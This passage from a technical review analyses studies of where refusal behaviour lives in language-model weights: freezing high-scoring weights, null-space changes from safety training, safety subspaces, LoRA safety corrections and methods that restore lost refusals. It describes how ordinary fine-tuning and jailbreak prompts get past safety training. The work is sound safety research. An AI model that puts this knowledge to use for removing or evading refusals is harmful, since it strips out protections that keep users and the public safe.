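If the selected weights stored the refusals, freezing them should preserve the refusals while the model learns something else. Wei and colleagues tested this on the smaller model by freezing the weights with the highest safety scores and fine-tuning the rest on ordinary instructions. Such fine-tuning can weaken refusals even when the data contain nothing harmful. The table shows the share of harmful requests that the model did not refuse afterwards.

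| Share of weights frozen | 10 training examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 10% | 52% | 92% | 94% |
| 29% | 38% | 91% | 94% |
| 48% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

Freezing 10% of the weights made no difference, although this set was more than three times as large as the isolated 3% and probably contained most of those weights. Freezing two thirds of the weights helped after 10 examples but hardly at all after 100. Even the benefit after 10 examples may have little to do with which weights were frozen, because a model that can train only a third of its weights will often learn less from 10 examples, whichever third it is. The comparison included no random sets of frozen weights to test this.

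The frozen weights kept their values from safety training, but the refusals still disappeared, so those values can't produce refusals on their own. Refusals can depend on a weight even if freezing it doesn't preserve them. Suppose a model refuses a request whenever w1·x1 + w2·x2 exceeds 0.5, and harmful requests have the inputs (1, 1). Safety training raised w1 from 0 to 1 and left w2 at 0. Zeroing w1 lowers the total from 1 to 0, so the refusals depend on it. But if w1 is frozen at 1, later training can still lower w2 to −0.6. The total is then 0.4, and the model no longer refuses.

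Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may create new pathways around the original safety mechanism. In the example, w2 counteracts w1 without creating a new pathway. In a deep network, training can also change the earlier layers, so that a frozen weight receives different inputs. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. In all three, refusal depends on many weights outside the frozen set, so a list of indispensable weights covers only part of the mechanism.

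### What safety training does to a weight matrix

Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, studied the changes themselves. They built an artificial language in which each instruction combines a task with an object. Whether an instruction is safe depends on the combination, much as designing a cycle is harmless, designing a bomb is not, and asking for the history of bombs is acceptable. They trained a small model first to carry out the instructions, then to answer unsafe combinations with a special empty token.

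The researchers compared three forms of safety training: imitation of preferred answers, DPO, and unlearning, which also penalizes unwanted answers. They found that all three made small changes to the feed-forward weights that moved unsafe inputs specifically into the null space of a weight matrix, the set of inputs that the matrix turns into zero. Safe and unsafe inputs formed separate clusters inside the model. Inputs designed to get around the training had activations closer to those of safe inputs, so they didn't trigger the new response.

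A single empty token is much simpler than a written refusal. Jain and colleagues also checked their findings on Llama 2 and Llama 3 where they could, by comparing the pre-trained models with their chat versions, which differ in instruction training as well as safety training.

This kind of change can be hard to find with a score for single weights. Suppose one row of a feed-forward matrix is (3, 1), unsafe inputs point along (1, 1), and safe inputs point along (1, −1). Safety training changes the row to (1, −1).

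| Row | Weights | Output for unsafe input (1, 1) | Output for safe input (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | (3, 1) | 4 | 2 |
| After safety training | (1, −1) | 0 | 2 |
| First weight reverted | (3, −1) | 2 | 4 |
| Second weight reverted | (1, 1) | 2 | 0 |

The trained row no longer responds to unsafe inputs and gives the same output as before for safe ones. Reverting either weight undoes half of the effect on unsafe inputs and also changes the output for safe ones. Here, the result of safety training lies in one precise direction that involves both weights. In a real matrix with thousands of columns, a change along one direction can alter nearly every weight.

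Absolute change gives both weights a score of 2, so it ranks them equally. The movement score does worse. By the small-step formula, with learning rate η, the first weight gets (1 − 9)/2η = −4/η, which would put it near the bottom of a ranking. The second gets (1 − 1)/2η = 0, the same as a weight that never moved. Training that suppresses an output often shrinks weights or reverses their signs, and the movement score was not designed to find such changes.

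Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) did use absolute change in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, to study why some harmless training examples weaken a model's alignment, which covers helpfulness and truthfulness as well as safety. Within selected groups of weights, they took the 1,000 that alignment training had changed most. They then compared each example's gradient on these weights with the direction that leads back to the pre-trained model.

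In the last layer of Qwen2.5-7B, the average cosine similarity for attention's output matrix was 0.276 for the examples with the largest gradients and 0.244 for those with medium-sized gradients. In the middle layers it was −0.004 for both. Two unrelated lists of 1,000 numbers typically have a similarity of about 0.03 in either direction, so the last-layer figures are well above chance. The results for Llama 3.1 8B were weaker. The feed-forward weights in its last layer had similarities of 0.104 and 0.102, and the value matrix had similarities of −0.029 and −0.033.

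Bach and colleagues call this part of their work preliminary, but they also describe the last-layer weights as critical for alignment. Their comparison can't establish that, because they didn't revert or graft any weights, or examine weights that alignment changed less. Also, gradient descent moves weights against the gradient, so a positive similarity means a step back towards the pre-trained model only if the reported gradients already have the sign of the update.

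### Is there a safety subspace?

If safety training works along directions, a researcher can look for a subspace, meaning all combinations of a small set of directions. Several methods for preserving safety assume that such a subspace exists and that general ability lies mostly outside it. In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption on five Llama and Qwen models with about 1 to 7 billion weights.

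They computed two task vectors for each model. One was the difference between the developer's aligned model and its base model, and the other came from training the base model on safe answers. Singular value decomposition splits each matrix of changes into directions and ranks them by how much of the change they account for. The top directions formed the candidate safety subspace. The researchers then fine-tuned the safe models on either mathematics problems or harmful examples, and measured how much of each new update Δ lay inside the subspace:

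share inside = ‖PΔ‖² / ‖Δ‖²

Here P projects the update onto the subspace, and the double bars give a matrix's overall size. If the subspace were specific to safety, we would expect it to contain a larger share of the harmful update than of the mathematics update. It contained about the same share of each, and both shares grew in proportion to the number of directions in the subspace, as they did for random subspaces.

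Ponkshe and colleagues also tested models that kept only the part of the update inside the subspace. They report that top directions improved mathematics more than random directions did after useful training, and increased harmfulness more after harmful training. The table shows harmfulness on a scale from 1 to 5 after harmful training, with three quarters of the directions kept.

| Model | Before training | Top directions | Random choice among the same directions | Directions of a random matrix | Complete update |
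|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.55 | 1.90 | 1.92 | 1.83 | 2.09 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2.80 | 3.66 | 3.55 | 3.56 | 4.07 |

These differences are small, and in the Qwen model the top directions did no better than directions chosen at random from all the singular directions. The evidence that the top directions are especially powerful is therefore weaker than the evidence that they are not specific to safety.

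In a further experiment, Ponkshe and colleagues used training data that was 20% harmful and 80% mathematics. They removed the part of the update that lay inside the subspace, hoping to reduce harmfulness while preserving mathematical ability, but both declined together. Removing the top directions reduced mathematical ability more than removing random ones did, for a similar reduction in harmfulness. They also compared the updates from useful, harmful and safety training. The harmful and safety updates were never the most similar pair, and were sometimes the least similar.

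Part of this overlap may come from starting from a base model, since the largest directions may then mostly reflect learning to answer questions at all. The experiments are strong evidence against using these particular subspaces to locate safety. They don't establish whether a narrower comparison would find something more specific, or whether safety has a location that no linear subspace can describe.

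The paper also reports that harmful and helpful prompts activate overlapping regions of the model. This can be true even though Jain and colleagues found separate clusters, because two groups of activations can vary along the same directions and still have different averages along one of them.

### Unrelated weight changes with a similar effect

Arazzi, Kembu and colleagues (2026), in *You Snooze, You Lose*, made a narrower comparison using LoRA adapters, small sets of changes that specialize a base model in a field such as medicine, law or chemistry. For each of eight fields, they trained one adapter on the field's data alone and another on the same data plus safety examples. Subtracting the first adapter from the second gives that field's safety correction. The base models had no refusal training, so any refusals had to come from the adapter.

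In Qwen2.5-7B, each adapter changes 196 matrices. Comparing the corrections for each matrix across all 28 pairs of the eight fields gives 5,488 comparisons. Their cosine similarity averaged 0.028 and never exceeded 0.30. The similarity between an adapter and its own safe version averaged 0.207. Arazzi and colleagues conclude that no single fixed direction can make an arbitrary adapter safe.

The effect on activations looked much more uniform. Earlier research had found that refusal in aligned models depends largely on one direction in their activations. Arazzi and colleagues estimated this direction from the average difference between the base model's activations on harmful and harmless prompts. They then repaired an adapter with a learned correction, described below. Near the last layer, the repair moved harmful prompts by 36.7 along this direction and harmless questions from the adapter's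 field by only 6.1. This supports a common mechanism, but it is evidence about the repair method, not a comparison of the eight original corrections.

Even a similarity as low as 0.028 can hide a common component, as with the reinforcement-learning task vectors. Here, that component could make up about 17% of each correction's length (the square root of 0.028). The similarity is far higher than chance would produce, because unrelated matrices with millions of entries typically have a similarity below 0.001. The adapters themselves also suggest a common component, because their average similarity between fields was 0.085 with safety examples and 0.034 without them.

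Random differences between training runs probably also lower the figure, since each correction is the difference between two separately trained adapters. If pairs trained for the same field with different random seeds gave equally dissimilar corrections, the low figure would be weak evidence of a difference between medicine and law. Whatever the cause, the weights that change most in one field's correction are poor predictors of those that change most in another's.

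### Repairs that revert the changes

Other researchers have used supposed safety weights to repair models that lost their refusals during later fine-tuning. *Separate the Wheat from the Chaff* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) starts from a safe chat model and a version of it fine-tuned on a new task. It computes a safety vector by subtracting the weights of an unsafe version from those of the safe model. The method then finds the weight changes from the new task whose sign conflicts with the safety vector, ranks them by Fisher information measured on the safe model's refusals, and reverts the highest-ranked ones. It adjusts the remaining task changes to compensate, using the curvature of the loss much as Kurtic and colleagues did for pruning.

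The table gives results for the 7-billion-weight chat version of Llama 2. The safety columns show the percentage of responses that a separate model judged harmless. The original chat model scored about 99.9 on direct harmful requests and 83.0 on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around refusals.

| Task and stage | Direct harmful requests | Jailbreaks | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, before repair | 80.1 | 35.3 | 43.1 |
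| Mathematics, after repair | 99.6 | 79.7 | 42.9 |
| Programming, before repair | 70.0 | 27.4 | 19.0 |
| Programming, after repair | 99.0 | 81.1 | 19.0 |
| Chinese, before repair | 90.1 | 56.2 | 36.9 |
| Chinese, after repair | 98.8 | 85.3 | 37.1 |

Reverting the selected changes works very well as a practical repair. To judge whether the scores also locate the weights that carry safety training, we need the control experiment, in which Wu and colleagues reverted randomly chosen changes. This improved safety too, but usually reduced task performance much more. Safety improves even with random choices because each reverted change brings the model closer to the original, and reverting all of them fully restores the original's safety. The selection therefore helps mainly by finding changes that the task doesn't need.

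Another comparison in the same study suggests the loss of safety was spread over many weights. DARE drops weight changes at random, so an effect stays intact only if many weights contribute to it. After DARE, the mathematics model still scored 43.0 on its task, and its safety scores were as poor as before, at 80.2 and 34.5.

### Repairs that add a correction

In *LSSF*, Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2026) leave the task changes in place and add a correction. They run harmful requests and refusals through the safe model and find the main directions of each layer's outputs. They then project the safety vector onto these directions and add the resulting low-rank vector to the fine-tuned model. The number of directions they use in each layer depends on how evenly the layer's outputs are spread over them.

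After training to classify news articles, Qwen2.5-7B refused 9% of the harmful requests in AdvBench, a common test set, and Llama 3.1 8B refused 4%. The correction raised both figures to 100% and changed classification accuracy by no more than one point. RESTA, an earlier method that adds the complete safety vector, raised the Llama model's refusals to only 51% and lowered its accuracy from 86% to 69%. After full fine-tuning on medical questions, the correction raised refusals from 21% to 99% in Qwen and from 11% to 99% in Llama, with a small loss in answer quality.

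A separate experiment gives better evidence that the projection separates safety from other changes. Zhou and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to resist jailbreaks. This lowered its score on hard reasoning tasks from 68.3 to 20.0 and on instruction following from 81.7 to 35.0. They then added only the projected part of that training to the original model. Refusals on AdvBench were as high as with the full training, at 98%, while the model scored 68.5 on reasoning and 81.9 on instruction following. Most of the damage must have come from the part that the projection discarded.

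The paper concludes that safety occupies a stable subspace isolated from general ability. But it reports comparisons only with other repair methods, not with random subspaces that have the same number of directions. Projection can also shorten a vector, and a shorter vector usually does less damage whatever its direction. The result doesn't contradict the findings of Ponkshe and colleagues, because one vector in a subspace can restore refusals even if other updates in the same subspace improve mathematical performance or increase harmfulness.

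A correction can work even when it is applied to a weight that later training never changed. In the earlier example, w1 stayed frozen at 1 while fine-tuning lowered w2 to −0.6, and the model stopped refusing. Adding 0.6 to w1 brings the total back to 1 and restores the refusals, even though the damage occurred in w2.

The repairs by Arazzi and colleagues show the same thing in real models. The three existing methods they tested, which use one fixed safety subspace, reduced the share of successful harmful requests by 14% to 25% relative to the unrepaired adapters. Their own method, which trains a network to predict a correction for each adapter, reduced it by 85%. The existing methods may have been at a disadvantage, since most were designed to restore alignment the model once had. Two of the three therefore ran on chat models, but without a subspace fitted to the adapter's field.

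The learned corrections barely resemble what safety training did. The method blends the outputs of two networks. In Qwen2.5-7B, the more cautious network moved an adapter by 0.23 of the distance to its safe version, but the cosine similarity between this movement and the direction of the safe version was only 0.10. The adapter therefore moved only about 2.3% of the way (0.23 × 0.10), and because the rest of the movement was perpendicular to that direction, it ended up no closer to the safe version. Yet the share of harmful requests that succeeded, according to one of the three safety judges, fell from 73% to 34%.

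The more aggressive network lowered that share to 5% by moving the adapters from all fields to almost the same place, with an average similarity of 0.909. The adapters lost much of their specialization as a result. A single generic correction can therefore restore refusals if the adapter's expertise doesn't matter. Successful repairs can reveal useful directions, but many different directions work, and they need not resemble the changes that safety training made.

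Grafting and reverting those changes is a more direct test. *Crafting Reversible SFT Behaviors in Large Language Models* found that masks applied after refusal training could revert only about a third of the changes if the model was to keep refusing. The remaining two thirds is far more than the 3% of weights that Wei and colleagues isolated, but the two figures measure different things. The 3% are weights that refusals need more than general ability does, whether or not safety training changed them, while the masks cover only the changes that training made.
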